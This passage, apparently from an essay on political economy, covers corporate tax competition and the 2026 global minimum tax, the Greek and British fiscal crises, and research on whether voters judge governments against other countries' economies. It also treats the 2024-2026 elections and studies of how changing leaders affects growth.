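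Although corporate tax rates fell, corporate tax revenue in the 21 countries rose from 2.7 to 3.8 per cent of output, as governments closed exemptions and profits grew. Total tax revenue hardly changed, and Denmark still collected almost half of its output in tax, while the United States collected about a quarter. Governments adjusted the tax that companies could most easily avoid, but their tax systems otherwise remained different.

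Some theorists of the "competition state" expected international markets to eliminate uncompetitive institutions, much as they eliminate uncompetitive firms. Genschel and Seelkopf point out that evidence for this is hard to find. The fall in corporate tax rates is at most an example of selection by copying, in which governments adopt each other's policies.

### The global minimum tax in 2026

The fall in corporate tax rates has stopped, at least for now. According to the OECD's *Corporate Tax Statistics* (2026), the average rate across a much larger group of countries fell from 28.0 per cent in 2000 to 21.5 per cent in 2019, and was 21.2 per cent in both 2020 and 2026. OECD figures for 2025 still show large differences, with 26 of 145 countries and territories at 30 per cent or more and 11 with a zero rate or no corporate tax.

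In 2021 more than 135 governments also backed a minimum tax, under which multinational companies with revenue above €750 million pay at least 15 per cent on their profits in each country where they operate. If a company earns €100 million in a country that taxes it at 5 per cent, it owes a further €10 million, before any exemptions. The low-tax country can collect this itself. If it doesn't, the parent company's country can, and a further rule lets other countries collect what is left. A rate below 15 per cent then saves the company nothing, so the low-tax country has reason to collect the extra tax rather than leave it to another country.

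The plan survived the withdrawal of the United States in January 2025. According to the International Bar Association's *Unpicking Pillar Two*, President Donald Trump objected that the plan let other countries tax American income, and he threatened retaliation. In January 2026 the 147 members of the negotiating group adopted a compromise. Groups with American parent companies no longer face the rules that let foreign governments tax their profits in third countries, but they still pay the minimum taxes that countries charge on profits earned within their own borders. The campaigner Zorka Milin said the deal "simultaneously waters down and preserves" the minimum tax.

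More than 60 countries had implemented the tax by August 2026, according to *Cross-border Tax Planning After OECD Pillar Two* (2026), an article by GGI Global Alliance, a network of advisory firms. Mondaq's *OECD Releases New Pillar Two Guidance* (2026) reports that in September the negotiators published a framework for checking one another's laws. Ireland, long the best-known winner of tax competition, expects to gain from the tax. Its deputy prime minister, Simon Harris, expects it to raise €5 billion in 2027 and €3 billion a year over the longer term, according to The Irish Times' *OECD ‘top-up’ corporate tax to deliver €5bn boost to exchequer next year* (2026).

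The minimum tax can't fully explain why rates stopped falling, because they levelled off around 2020 and the first countries applied it in 2024. The expectation of a deal may have helped stop the fall. The tax also doesn't end competition. GGI Global Alliance notes that the rules exempt some profits linked to local wages and physical assets, and treat certain refundable tax credits favourably. Countries can still compete for factories and offices, and can pay companies to come instead of taxing them less. But the agreement shows that governments can limit competition that seemed to force them to cut rates, even without full American participation.

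### Rodrik's trilemma and what investors watch

The economist Dani Rodrik thinks economic integration can take important decisions away from voters. In his trilemma, a country can't fully combine deep economic integration, national sovereignty and democratic politics. If it wants integration and sovereignty, its government must adopt the policies traders and investors prefer, even when voters want something else. If it wants integration and democracy, it must move democracy to an international level, as a fully federal Europe would. If it wants sovereignty and democracy, it must accept barriers to trade or capital, as most countries did in the decades after 1945.

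Rodrik's example is Argentina, which fixed its peso to the dollar in 1991 and opened its economy. A long recession began at the end of the decade. The government cut spending to keep the peg and lenders' confidence, and in December 2001 it limited withdrawals from bank accounts. Riots forced the president to resign, and his successors stopped paying the foreign debt and abandoned the peg. Domestic politics had overridden Argentina's commitment to integration, but the economy shrank by about 11 per cent in 2002.

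Most countries are less constrained than Argentina was. The political scientist Layna Mosley interviewed professional investors and studied interest rates on government bonds to find out which policies they react to. When assessing rich countries, investors watched inflation and the government's deficit closely but paid little attention to whether the government spent its money on pensions or roads, how it taxed people or how it regulated jobs. Mosley called investors' influence on these governments strong but narrow. When assessing poorer countries, investors worried more about default and examined a much wider range of policies.

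This helps explain why Denmark and the United States can both borrow cheaply despite very different taxes and welfare systems. It also suggests that Rodrik's conflict becomes severe mainly when a country has large debts, a fixed currency, or both, as Greece had in 2015.

### Greece in 2015

Greece used the euro, so it could not devalue its currency or create money to pay its debts. In October 2009 a new government revealed that the budget deficit was far larger than its predecessor had reported. It was eventually put at about 15 per cent of output. Investors demanded ever higher interest. In May 2010 Greece took its first rescue loan from other euro countries and the IMF, and in return promised to cut spending, raise taxes and reform its economy. By 2013 the economy had shrunk by about a quarter, and more than a quarter of workers had no job.

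On 25 January 2015 Greek voters replaced their government. Syriza, a left-wing party that had promised to end austerity and keep the euro, won 36 per cent of the vote and 149 of the 300 seats. Its leader, Alexis Tsipras, formed a coalition with a small right-wing party. Greece still owed about four-fifths of its debt to public institutions such as the IMF and to other governments, which answered to their own voters.

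The European Central Bank soon stopped accepting Greek government bonds as security for its ordinary loans. Greek banks could still borrow through an emergency scheme, which the European Central Bank could limit. In February the new government accepted a four-month extension of the existing rescue programme. Months of talks followed, and depositors moved money out of the country.

Early on 27 June, Tsipras called a referendum on the creditors' latest terms. The European Central Bank then refused to raise the limit on emergency loans. The government closed the banks to stop them from running out of cash and limited withdrawals to €60 a day. On 30 June Greece missed a payment of about €1.5 billion to the IMF, and the rescue programme expired.

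On 5 July, 61 per cent of voters rejected the terms. A week later, after an all-night summit, Tsipras accepted a new programme that was harsher in several respects. The German finance ministry had proposed that Greece might leave the euro for at least five years, and the banks could not have reopened normally without more emergency loans. The programme offered up to €86 billion and required pension cuts, higher sales taxes and a fund to sell or manage €50 billion of state property.

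Tsipras lost the support of some of his party's MPs and passed the agreement with opposition votes. He then called another election for September and returned to office with 35 per cent of the vote. The programme ran until August 2018.

The old agreement had demanded a budget surplus of 3 per cent of output before interest payments in 2015. The new one allowed a small deficit, partly because the economy had worsened again. Greece could also have left the euro, but polls showed that most Greeks wanted to stay, and the government had not prepared a new currency. Still, voters got much the same policy on the budget, pensions and privatisation, even after changing their government and then voting against that policy. For those years, the Greek government lost much of its power, although the state kept its borders, elections and seat at the United Nations.

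Competition among investors explains only the first part of this, when investors stopped lending because of the deficit and the false figures. After 2010, other governments set the terms, and they chose to demand reforms in areas ranging from pharmacies to tax collection. Private lenders would probably have cared about far fewer of these reforms.

### Britain in 2022

Britain was in a stronger position than Greece because it borrowed in its own currency and had its own central bank, but its government still changed course within weeks. Liz Truss became prime minister on 6 September 2022, after about 81,000 Conservative Party members voted for her. On 23 September her finance minister, Kwasi Kwarteng, announced tax cuts of about £45 billion a year, funded by borrowing. He cancelled a planned rise in corporation tax from 19 to 25 per cent and proposed to abolish the top rate of income tax.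 The government already planned to spend tens of billions on household and business energy bills, and inflation was close to 10 per cent. Kwarteng published no forecast from the independent body that normally checks the budget.

Investors sold British bonds and the pound. On 26 September the pound briefly fell to a record low of about $1.03. The interest rate on thirty-year government bonds rose from under 4 per cent to about 5 per cent in a few days.

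Pension funds made the fall in bond prices much worse. Many had borrowed money to buy more long-term government bonds, using bonds as security. When bond prices fell, lenders demanded more security. The funds sold bonds to raise cash, which pushed prices down further and led to more demands. The Bank of England began buying bonds on 28 September and bought £19.3 billion worth over the next two and a half weeks. Researchers at the Bank later attributed at least half of the fall in prices to forced selling by these funds.

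On 3 October the government dropped its plan for the top rate of income tax. On 14 October Truss dismissed Kwarteng and restored the rise in corporation tax. Three days later, his successor, Jeremy Hunt, reversed most of the remaining tax cuts. Labour now led by around 30 points in some polls, and many Conservative members of parliament wanted Truss to go. She announced her resignation on 20 October, after just over six weeks in office, and Rishi Sunak succeeded her without an election.

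Truss's own party removed her, because the bond market crisis had destroyed her authority and her standing with voters. The Conservatives stayed in power until July 2024, when voters reduced them to 121 of 650 seats. Forced selling caused much of the crisis, so the size of the market's reaction is a poor measure of how bad investors thought the policy was.

Investors wanted Britain to reduce its deficit, but elected politicians still chose who would pay for it. This fits Mosley's findings better than the idea that governments must always cut taxes to please investors. Kwarteng had cancelled the rise in corporation tax partly to attract business, and restoring it helped to calm lenders. Hunt's plan in November relied roughly equally on tax rises and spending cuts.

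### What competition punishes and what it ignores

Inefficiency hurts a country when people who can easily take their money or skills elsewhere notice it. Large deficits and high inflation are the clearest cases because they threaten lenders directly, and investors can sell bonds in seconds. High taxes on mobile profits also drive money away, especially from small countries. A country that pays its scientists badly or obstructs their work may lose them too, though more slowly.

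Most government waste affects people who can't easily leave. In Italy, for example, the World Bank estimated that enforcing a contract took more than three years both in the early 2010s and around 2020, compared with about sixteen months in Germany. The interest rate on Italy's ten-year bonds rose above 7 per cent in November 2011, and Silvio Berlusconi resigned as prime minister that month. In early 2021 the rate was below 1 per cent, though the courts were still slow. Investors had feared in 2011 that Italy would default or leave the euro, and by 2021 the European Central Bank was buying large amounts of its bonds.

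A country can also win this competition without becoming more efficient. Ireland's measured output grew by about 25 per cent in 2015, largely because multinational companies had moved patents and other assets there. Ireland's low tax rate had attracted profits that the companies earned mostly elsewhere.

Slow courts, poor schools and badly planned hospitals may eventually reduce growth and tax revenue, and lenders may then notice. But that can take decades, and a country with a modest deficit can remain inefficient throughout. Most of the harm falls on its own residents, and in a democracy they can vote against the government.

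## What voters remove governments for

Elections could put pressure on a badly run country even when no foreign army threatens it and investors don't care. If the country falls behind its neighbours, voters may notice, blame the government and choose another one.

Political scientists call it retrospective voting when people judge a government by what happened while it held office rather than by what it promises. It can improve government because voters get rid of incompetent or dishonest politicians, and because politicians who fear defeat may govern better.

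Voters in democracies respond to the economy. Burke (2011) cites ten studies, the oldest from 1971, and reports that such research generally finds that growth helps incumbents win elections. But a government can preside over growth it didn't cause. To reward good management, voters need some idea of how the economy would have done under an average government, and they can get one by comparing their country's performance with that of other countries. Judging a government this way is called benchmarking.

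### Judging a governor by the neighbours

The economists Timothy Besley and Anne Case (1995) showed in *Incumbent behavior* how such comparisons could help voters. They describe a "yardstick competition" in which politicians have to care about what their counterparts elsewhere are doing, because voters compare them.

The working-paper version, Besley and Case (1992), begins with two kinds of governor. Good ones charge taxpayers what public services cost, while bad ones add a fixed amount for their own use. Costs can change, for instance when medical care for the poor becomes more expensive, and only the governor knows by how much. Voters who see a tax rise can't tell whether costs went up or the governor is collecting extra for himself. They vote him out when the tax is so high that an untried replacement is more likely to be good than he is.

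Suppose a neighbouring state has exactly the same changes in costs. If one governor raises taxes further than the other, he must be padding the bill, and his voters remove him. A bad governor can now survive only if the neighbouring governor is bad too. Let p be the chance that any governor is good, and F the chance that costs are low enough for a bad governor's tax to look acceptable. Then:

chance that voters re-elect a bad governor, without a comparison = (1 − p) × F

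chance that voters re-elect a bad governor, with a comparison = (1 − p)² × F

If half of all governors are good and F is 60 per cent, the comparison cuts the chance from 30 to 15 per cent.

Some bad governors who understand this will take less in their first term to pass as good, then take more in their second. But if costs are high and the neighbour's taxes are low, a bad governor may expect to lose anyway and take as much as he can before he goes. Comparison with neighbours can therefore raise taxes in some states for a while, even though it leads voters to remove bad governors more often.

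Besley and Case tested the idea on elections for governor in 48 American states between 1960 and 1989. They counted a governor as defeated if he lost, or if he could have stood again but retired without seeking a seat in Congress. Tax rises over the previous two years made defeat more likely, and tax rises in neighbouring states made it less likely by almost exactly the same amount. A governor who raised taxes as much as his neighbours did was therefore hardly more likely to be defeated. Voters seem to have treated incomes the same way in the longer of the two data sets, where income growth in neighbouring states hurt a governor nearly as much as growth in his own state helped him.

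The tax result is less certain than this pattern suggests. The more accurate tax data cover only 85 elections, and in the final estimates the effect of neighbouring states' taxes narrowly misses the usual threshold for statistical significance. Besley and Case also report an objection from the economist Richard Zeckhauser. Voters might judge a tax rise by their own sense of what is reasonable in a bad year, without comparing it with taxes in neighbouring states, and those taxes might happen to track what voters consider reasonable.

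Migration, at least, is a poor alternative explanation. If people who disliked a tax rise moved away, as in Tiebout's model, the remaining voters would be more content and the governor would be safer.

Governors also raised taxes when neighbouring states did, by roughly 7 to 15 cents for each dollar of their neighbours' increase in the final estimates. This looks like selection by copying, motivated by governors' fear of the voters.

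Such comparisons are easy to make between American states, which share a currency, a language and a federal government. Besley and Case chose adjacent states partly because their residents follow the same news. Even under similar conditions, the effect doesn't always appear. Federico Revelli looked for it in British local elections between 1979 and 1990 and didn't find it.

### How much a comparison can reveal

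An invented example shows how much is at stake. Suppose that a country's growth during a government's term has three parts:

growth = average growth + competence + world shock + local luck

The average is the same everywhere, so growth varies only because of competence, the world shock and local luck. Suppose these three are independent, with variances of 1, 4 and 1. The total variance is 6, so competence explains one sixth of the variation in growth. If voters subtract the world shock, the remaining variance is 2, and competence explains half of it.

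Suppose average growth is 2 per cent. A poor government lowers growth by one point but takes office in a boom that adds two, so the economy grows by 3 per cent. A good government raises growth by one point but takes office in a slump that takes away two, so the economy grows by 1 per cent. Voters who look only at growth keep the poor government and dismiss the good one.

If the three parts follow normal distributions, we can also calculate how often voters would make the right choice. The table assumes that they re-elect any government whose result is above average. Competence is in standard deviations, with the average government at zero.

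| What voters look at | Share of variation due to competence | Governments they judge correctly | Average competence of those they re-elect |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Growth alone | 17% | 63% | 0.33 |
| Growth minus half the world shock | 33% | 70% | 0.46 |
| Growth minus the whole world shock | 50% | 75% | 0.56 |

A coin toss would be right half the time. Voters who look only at growth beat that by 13 percentage points, and voters who benchmark fully beat it by 25. Elections therefore select for competence in every row of the table, but full benchmarking nearly doubles the effect.

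Even voters who benchmark perfectly against other countries misjudge a quarter of governments, because they can't separate a government's performance from luck that affects only their own country. Like Alchian's runners, a government also only has to do better than its rivals, even if all of them neglect their schools.

### Do voters compare?

Leigh (2009), in *Does the world economy swing national elections?*, used 268 national elections held between 1978 and 1999 to test whether voters reward governments for competence or for luck. He treated world growth as luck and a country's growth relative to the world as competence. Harford (2009), in *How can we tell incompetent from unlucky government?*, reports that the typical government had a 57 per cent chance of re-election, which rose to 64 per cent with an extra point of world growth and to 60 per cent with an extra point of growth relative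 to the world. The working paper, Leigh (2004), had put the two effects at 9 and 4 per cent, so the exact sizes depend on the method, but in both versions luck had about twice the effect of competence.

To compare this with later studies, it helps to write the test as an equation:

support = a × (national growth − world growth) + b × world growth

Rearranging gives:

support = a × national growth + (b − a) × world growth

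If voters benchmark fully, b is zero, because they give the government no credit for a world boom. If they ignore the rest of the world, b equals a, and world growth disappears from the second line. In Leigh's results a is about 3 and b about 7, so voters did worse than if they had ignored the rest of the world. If two economies both grew by 3 per cent, one while the world grew by 4 per cent and the other while it grew by 2, then on Leigh's figures the government whose economy lagged behind the world was about 8 percentage points more likely to win.

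With these weights in the invented example, competence would explain only about 4 per cent of the variation in voters' verdicts, and voters would judge 57 per cent of governments correctly.

One reason to distrust such an extreme result is that the 268 elections in the sample cover only 22 years, so world growth took only about 22 different values. A few good years for incumbents, such as the late 1990s, could account for much of the effect, and those years differed from others in more than growth. In *Ideology, Competence and Luck*, Maloney and Pickering applied the same definitions of luck and competence to elections since 1960. They found that competence mattered a great deal, especially in rich democracies, and that luck affected the vote for right-wing governments but not left-wing ones.

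Australian state elections support Leigh's view, because state governments have even less influence over the world economy than national governments do. *Weather, sharks and the world economy* (Leigh 2015) describes a study of nearly 200 of these elections. A rise of one percentage point in American unemployment lowered an Australian state government's chance of re-election by 3 to 4 points. Voters in six of Australia's eight states and territories removed their governments between 1992 and 1995, after a world slump. In the boom of the early 2000s, almost every state government won re-election.

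The best-known evidence that voters judge their economy against other countries' economies comes from Kayser and Peress (2012). In *Benchmarking across Borders*, they split growth and unemployment in many democracies into a part shared with other countries and a national part. They found that the national part of growth mattered much more to the vote, with an effect up to twice as large as that of overall growth in ordinary studies of economic voting. They doubted that many voters look up foreign statistics. Journalists seem to make the comparison for them, by treating 1 per cent growth as bad news when neighbouring economies are growing by 3 per cent.

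In *Do Voters Benchmark Economic Performance?*, Arel-Bundock, Blais and Dassonneville (2021) objected to the way researchers had read such results. In the second equation above, a is also the effect of national growth when world growth stays the same, so a positive a shows only that voters respond to the economy, which nobody disputed. To show benchmarking, a study has to find that b is smaller than a, meaning that faster world growth hurts a government when national growth stays the same. Arel-Bundock and colleagues reanalysed the earlier data with this test and found only weak evidence of benchmarking. Selim Erdem Aytaç, another political scientist, whose work had supported benchmarking, disputed their conclusion.

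World and national growth tend to rise and fall together, which makes a and b hard to estimate separately, so both sides could be right about their own samples. The safest reading is that voters allow for world conditions only partly, if at all, which would put most democracies in the top two rows of the table.

### Commodity prices in Latin America

Latin America offers a cleaner test, because many countries there depend on the price of exports such as copper, oil and soybeans and on the American interest rate, neither of which their presidents control. When American rates are low, investors go abroad in search of higher returns. *Presidential success and the world economy* (Campello and Zucco, 2016) found that in a large group of Latin American countries these conditions strongly affected presidents' popularity and their chances of re-election.

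When the United States raised interest rates sharply around 1980, lending to Latin America largely stopped and a decade of crisis followed. Elected presidents who governed during the crisis were very unpopular and were rarely succeeded by someone from their own party. Most of the remaining military regimes also fell, so the shock removed both elected and military rulers, however well they had managed the economy.

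In *The World Economy, Political Control, and Presidential Success*, Carlin and Hellwig agreed that the world economy matters to the region's politics, but argued that its effect depends on how much control national policymakers have, rather than on whether a country exports commodities and saves little. If so, voters may be taking some account of what their president could have done.

Commodity exporters also show why the choice of benchmark matters. When copper is expensive, Chile will usually outgrow the world average under almost any government, so Peru, which also sells copper, is a much better benchmark than Germany.

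Voters may not choose the most informative comparison when they judge a government. *Which Comparison Counts?* (2026), a preprint based on a survey in Mexico, found that people preferred to compare their municipality with others nearby, which is sensible if nearby places face similar conditions. Political loyalty is a bigger problem. In experiments in France, Germany and Britain during the Covid-19 pandemic, people who could choose which foreign figures to see tended to pick ones that matched their existing opinion of the government.

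A single vote almost never decides an election, so, as Harford points out, a voter gains little by reading IMF reports to separate a government's skill from its luck. News can help voters somewhat in telling the two apart. Leigh found in a working paper that voters rewarded luck less in countries with more newspaper readers, but rewarded competence less in countries with more television viewers.

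### Sharks, droughts and short memories

Christopher Achen and Larry Bartels are more pessimistic. In *Democracy for Realists* (2016), they argue that voters punish governments whenever life gets worse, whatever the cause, which they call blind retrospection. Their most famous example is a series of shark attacks that killed four people in New Jersey in July 1916. They estimate that the attacks reduced Woodrow Wilson's vote in the state's beach counties by about 3 percentage points in that November's presidential election. In retelling this, Leigh puts the loss in these counties at around 10 points, but that figure fits two beach towns that Achen and Bartels examined separately.

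Anthony Fowler and Andrew Hall (2018) tested whether shark attacks affect elections in general. Using data on fatal attacks in American history and county results for presidential elections from 1872 to 2012, they found no consistent effect. The New Jersey result also shrank when they made other reasonable choices about which counties to treat as coastal and which to leave out. Achen and Bartels defended their estimate, but one summer in one state can't support a general theory of voters.

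Achen and Bartels's evidence on droughts and floods involves far more people. They estimated that 2.8 million Americans voted against Al Gore in 2000 because their states had been too dry or too wet. Governments don't control the weather, but voters aren't necessarily punishing them blindly, because a flood can reveal whether a government maintained the levees and how quickly it sent help.

Andrew Healy and Neil Malhotra (2009) found that American voters rewarded presidents for spending on relief after a disaster but not for spending on preparation beforehand, although a dollar of preparation saved about $15 of later damage. This matters more for efficiency than the finding about sharks, because a government may gain votes by letting a flood happen and then paying for relief. It gets little credit for preventing the flood, even though prevention saves lives and money.

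Achen and Bartels also found that American voters respond mainly to income growth in the months before an election and give little weight to the earlier years of the term. The invented example shows how much information about competence these voters lose. Suppose its variances describe a single year, competence stays the same for four years and each year's shocks are independent. Averaged over the four years, the world shock has a variance of 1 and local luck a variance of 0.25, so competence explains 44 per cent of the variation in growth without any benchmarking. Voters who remembered the whole term but ignored other countries would judge competence almost as well as voters who benchmarked perfectly but remembered only the last year.

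### The losses of 2024

In 2024 governments lost votes almost everywhere in the rich world. John Burn-Murdoch of the Financial Times found that the governing party's vote share fell in all ten major countries he examined in a database of elections. That had not happened before in the database's almost 120 years of records.

Governing parties usually lose some support, typically 2 or 3 percentage points per term, which makes a year of losses less surprising. If they lost votes in three out of four elections, and the results were independent, all ten would lose votes in about one year in eighteen. But many of the losses in 2024 were unusually large.

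Inflation is the obvious common cause. Prices rose quickly from 2021, after the pandemic disrupted supply and governments spent heavily. Energy prices then jumped when Russia invaded Ukraine. Inflation had fallen a long way by 2024, but prices stayed high. The economist Stefanie Stantcheva found in American surveys that people tend to credit pay rises to their own work and blame the government for higher prices, so workers may feel cheated even if their pay has kept up with prices.

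If inflation alone explained the results, voters would have punished their governments most in the countries where it rose most. The table compares seven countries, including some outside Burn-Murdoch's ten.

| Country | Peak inflation, 2022–23 | Change in governing side's vote share | What else was happening |
|---|---:|---:|---|
| Botswana | 15% | −22 points | Slump in diamond sales |
| Britain | 11% | −20 points | Truss crisis, scandals, hospital waiting lists |
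| United States | 9% | −3 points | Immigration, late change of candidate |
| Mexico | 9% | +7 points | Higher minimum wage and pensions |
| South Africa | 8% | −17 points | Power cuts, unemployment, a party split |
| India | 8% | −1 point | Concern about jobs |
| Japan | 4% | −8 points | Undeclared party funds |

The two countries with the highest inflation had the largest losses, but losses in the other five didn't rise with inflation. South Africa and India had similar peak inflation and very different election results. Japan's ruling party lost more support than the American Democrats after less than half as much inflation. The effect of inflation can't be measured from seven hand-picked countries, but they show that other things mattered too.

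Only some of the governing parties that lost votes also lost power. Those of Botswana, Britain and the United States left office, Botswana's after governing since independence in 1966. The governing parties of South Africa, India and Japan stayed in power, South Africa's by finding coalition partners, India's with the help of its allies, and Japan's without a majority.

The American result fits poorly with the idea that voters judge their economy against those of other countries. The United States grew by almost 3 per cent in 2024 and the euro area by less than 1, and their inflation had been similar. If voters had fully taken this comparison into account, it should have helped the Democrats, yet they lost. But they lost the popular vote by only 1.5 points, and their support fell much less than the British Conservatives' did. Voters may have given them some credit for the comparison, but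 not enough to keep them in office.

### The recovery of some incumbents in 2025 and 2026

The run of losses ended in 2025. Canada's Liberals were more than 20 points behind in the polls in January. They replaced Justin Trudeau with Mark Carney and won in April with 44 per cent of the vote, 11 points more than in 2021. Australia's Labor government, also behind early in the year, increased its majority in May. Norway's Labour government was re-elected in September.

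Falling inflation can't explain the Liberals' recovery in Canada, because inflation was already around 2 per cent when they were far behind in the polls. Carney was a new leader, and Donald Trump had imposed tariffs on Canada and talked of making it an American state. Many voters seem to have cared less about the Liberals' record than about who would stand up to him. Trump's unpopularity probably helped Labor in Australia as well.

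Other governments still lost in 2025. Germany's economy had shrunk for two years in a row when the Social Democrats fell from 26 to 16 per cent of the vote in February. In Bolivia, where inflation had passed 20 per cent and drivers queued for fuel, the party that had governed for most of the previous two decades won about 3 per cent of the presidential vote in August. South Korean voters removed the conservatives in June because their president had declared martial law the previous December, a reason that had little to do with the economy. Javier Milei's party, by contrast, won Argentina's midterm elections in October after he had cut annual inflation from over 200 per cent to about 32.

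Election results in early 2026 were also mixed. Japan's ruling party, which had lost its majority in both houses of parliament, chose Sanae Takaichi as leader and won more than two-thirds of the lower house in February. Like Canada's ruling party, it had changed leaders before the election.

Hungary fits the theory of benchmarking better than most cases. In April 2026 Péter Magyar's Tisza party defeated Viktor Orbán, who had been prime minister for sixteen years. Hungary's economy had barely grown for three years while Poland's grew steadily, and Hungary's household consumption per person was at or near the lowest in the European Union. Magyar made this decline a theme of his campaign. But he campaigned just as hard against corruption, and inflation had peaked at about 25 per cent in early 2023, so the result can't show how much the comparison with other countries influenced voters.

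### Redistribution, security, identity and honesty

Voters also reward governments for things other than efficiency, such as redistribution. In 2005 Uruguay began paying a monthly grant to its poorest households, which it selected using a poverty score. Marco Manacorda, Edward Miguel and Andrea Vigorito compared households just on either side of the cut-off, which were otherwise much alike. Those that received the money were 11 to 13 percentage points more likely to support the government. A grant like this may be good policy, but recipients' support doesn't show whether the rest of the administration works well.

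Brender and Drazen (2009), in *How Do Budget Deficits and Economic Growth Affect Reelection Prospects?*, studied 74 democracies from 1960 to 2003 and found no group of countries in which deficits helped governments win re-election. In rich countries and old democracies, deficits made re-election less likely, so voters there, like bondholders, favor smaller deficits.

Security can matter more to voters than almost everything else. El Salvador's murder rate fell from about 38 per 100,000 people in 2019 to about 2 in 2023, after Nayib Bukele's government jailed tens of thousands of suspected gang members, many of them without trial. He won about 85 per cent of the vote in 2024, although the constitution had long barred presidents from serving two terms in a row. Voters don't always punish a government for failing at security, though. In February 2026, with Costa Rica's murder rate near its record,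 the outgoing president's chosen successor, Laura Fernández, won in the first round after promising tougher measures against crime.

Loyalty to a party, religion or nation can change how voters see a government's results. When the presidency passes to the other party, many Republicans and Democrats reverse their opinions of the American economy within weeks, long before the new president could have affected it. A supporter of the governing party who thinks the economy is doing well has no reason to compare it with other countries' economies.

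Voters punish dishonesty when they get reliable information about it. In 2003 Brazil's federal government began choosing municipalities by lottery, auditing how they spent federal money and publishing the results. Claudio Ferraz and Frederico Finan (2008) compared mayors whose audits were published before the 2004 elections with equally corrupt mayors whose audits were published afterwards. Where auditors had found two violations, publication before the vote cut the mayor's chance of re-election by about 7 percentage points, and by more in places with a local radio station. This is good evidence that voters remove dishonest politicians, because a lottery decided which mayors' audits were published before the vote. But the effect was modest for most of the mayors exposed, and voters who remove a dishonest mayor may still get an honest one who manages poorly.

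These other concerns weaken selection for economic competence even if voters judge the economy perfectly. In the invented example, competence explained half of the variation in growth once voters had subtracted the world shock. If redistribution, security, identity and honesty together affect votes as much as this corrected growth figure does, and are unrelated to economic competence, then competence explains only a quarter of the variation in votes. Voters can reasonably choose a government for safe streets or a better pension rather than for its ability to win an economic contest with other countries.

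## What changes when a government is replaced

Dismissing a bad government helps a country only if the next one governs better. In the last section's invented example, voters who looked only at growth dismissed governments that were, on average, a third of a standard deviation less competent than the typical government. If governments of typical competence replace them, competence rises by that amount on average, which in the example adds about a third of a percentage point to yearly growth.

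The threat of dismissal can help even when nobody loses office, as it did with some of the bad governors in Besley and Case's study. But replacement also has drawbacks. New ministers have to learn the job, they may give experienced officials' posts to their own supporters, and companies may put off investing until they know what the new government will do.

### Elections that could have gone either way

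Comparing countries that changed their government with countries that didn't would be misleading, because voters tend to dismiss governments during recessions and economies usually recover whoever is in charge. Marx, Pons and Rollet (2024), in *Electoral Turnovers*, avoid much of this problem by focusing on close elections. A country whose government barely lost should otherwise resemble one whose government barely won. In the 2000 American presidential election, for example, Al Gore, the candidate of the governing Democrats, lost to George W. Bush by 266 electoral votes to 271.

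They collected the results of nearly 4,000 national elections between 1946 and 2018, and could identify an incumbent and a margin in 2,488 of them. They count an election as a turnover if the incumbent's candidate no longer comes first in a presidential election, or the incumbent party no longer has the most seats in parliament. By this definition, a party can lose office without a turnover. In Denmark in 2011, the governing party, Venstre, remained the largest, but the Social Democrats formed the next government.

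For each outcome, they subtract the country's figure in the year before the election from its average over the four years afterwards, and estimate:

change in outcome = α + β₁X + β₂(X × T) + γT + error

X is the challenger's lead over the incumbent. T is 1 if the challenger came out ahead and 0 otherwise. The two β terms let the outcome vary gradually with the size of the lead, so γ measures the jump in the outcome between incumbents who barely won and those who barely lost.

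| Outcome | Effect of the incumbent's defeat, in standard deviations | Significant at the 5 per cent level? |
|---|---:|---|
| Growth in output per person | +0.04 | No |
| Lower inflation | +0.43 | Yes |
| Lower unemployment | +0.22 | No |
| Trade relative to output | +0.25 | Yes |
| Economic index (the four above) | +0.27 | Yes |
| Human development | +0.20 | No |
| Quality of democracy | +0.19 | Yes |
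| General index | +0.28 | Yes |

The effect on growth, in the first row, matters most for economic efficiency. The estimate is close to zero but too imprecise to rule out a moderate gain or loss. Inflation contributes nearly half of the combined effect on the four economic measures. Voters and bondholders both like low inflation, but a country can lower inflation without using its workers and machines any better. The effect on trade is 0.25 with World Bank figures, but 0.18 and 0.06 with two other sources. The study is therefore good evidence that removing a government improves economic management, but weak evidence that it makes a country more productive.

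Marx and colleagues found no sign that the challengers were better politicians. Challengers who had recently governed improved outcomes as much as those who hadn't. Policy changed more after a defeat, mostly where results had been poor. New governments lowered inflation by 0.92 standard deviations in countries where it had been above the median, and hardly at all elsewhere. Unemployment followed the same pattern. Experts also judged new governments less corrupt than re-elected ones, and the gap widened over the term, although recorded corruption cases fell by a smaller and statistically insignificant amount.

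Incentives seem to be the best explanation. A new leader has a reputation to make, while one who has only just survived may expect to lose next time and take what he can. But if narrow survivors govern unusually badly, comparing new governments with them overstates the benefit of a typical change of government. When Marx and colleagues extended the comparison to elections that challengers won by up to 10 percentage points, the gain in the general index fell to between 0.16 and 0.18. There was also a smaller gain where oil prices had moved against the country and put the incumbent at a disadvantage, which suggests that replacing unlucky governments helps too.

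Cheating could distort the results as well. In elections that experts rated as unfair, incumbents won close races more often than chance would explain. Leaving these elections out doesn't change the main findings.

The method could understate how useful elections are. If fear of defeat makes every government behave better, winners and losers will both have improved, and the difference between them won't include this benefit.

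### Deaths in office

When economic growth and a country's leadership change together, either may have caused the other. To isolate the effect of leaders on growth, Jones and Olken (2005), in *Do Leaders Matter?*, studied leaders who died in office of natural causes or in accidents, because the timing of such deaths doesn't depend on the economy. They excluded assassinations, which may have political or economic causes, leaving 57 deaths between 1945 and 2000.

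They compared growth in the five years before each death with growth in the five years after it. Growth always fluctuates, so they checked whether it changed more around a death than it usually did in the same country. The variance of these changes was 31 per cent larger than expected. From this, one can work out how much leaders differ:

θ² = (J − 1) × σ² / T

Here θ is how much a leader who is one standard deviation better raises yearly growth. J is the variance around deaths divided by the normal variance, σ is the usual yearly variation in growth and T is the number of years on each side of a death. With J = 1.312, σ = 6 percentage points and T = 5, θ is about 1.5 percentage points a year. The calculation assumes that a successor's ability is unrelated to his predecessor's. If successive leaders tend to resemble each other, the true effect is larger.

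China's economy grew by 1.7 per cent a year under Mao Zedong and by 5.9 per cent a year after he died in 1976. Mozambique's economy shrank by an average of 7.7 per cent a year under Samora Machel, and grew by 2.4 per cent a year after he died in a plane crash in 1986. In most other cases the change was smaller, and in many, growth hardly changed.

On average, economic growth was almost the same after a leader's death as before it. Fatal illness removes both good and bad leaders, and their successors may be either. Leaders can therefore matter a great deal even though replacing them at random barely changes average growth.

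Jones and Olken found the effect only in autocracies, where a one-standard-deviation increase in leader quality raised annual growth by about 2.1 percentage points. It was strongest where the ruler faced no political parties or legislature. The choice of leader therefore matters most in countries whose people have the least say in it. But only 22 of the deaths occurred in democracies, so the study could easily have missed a moderate effect there.

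### Leadership or luck?

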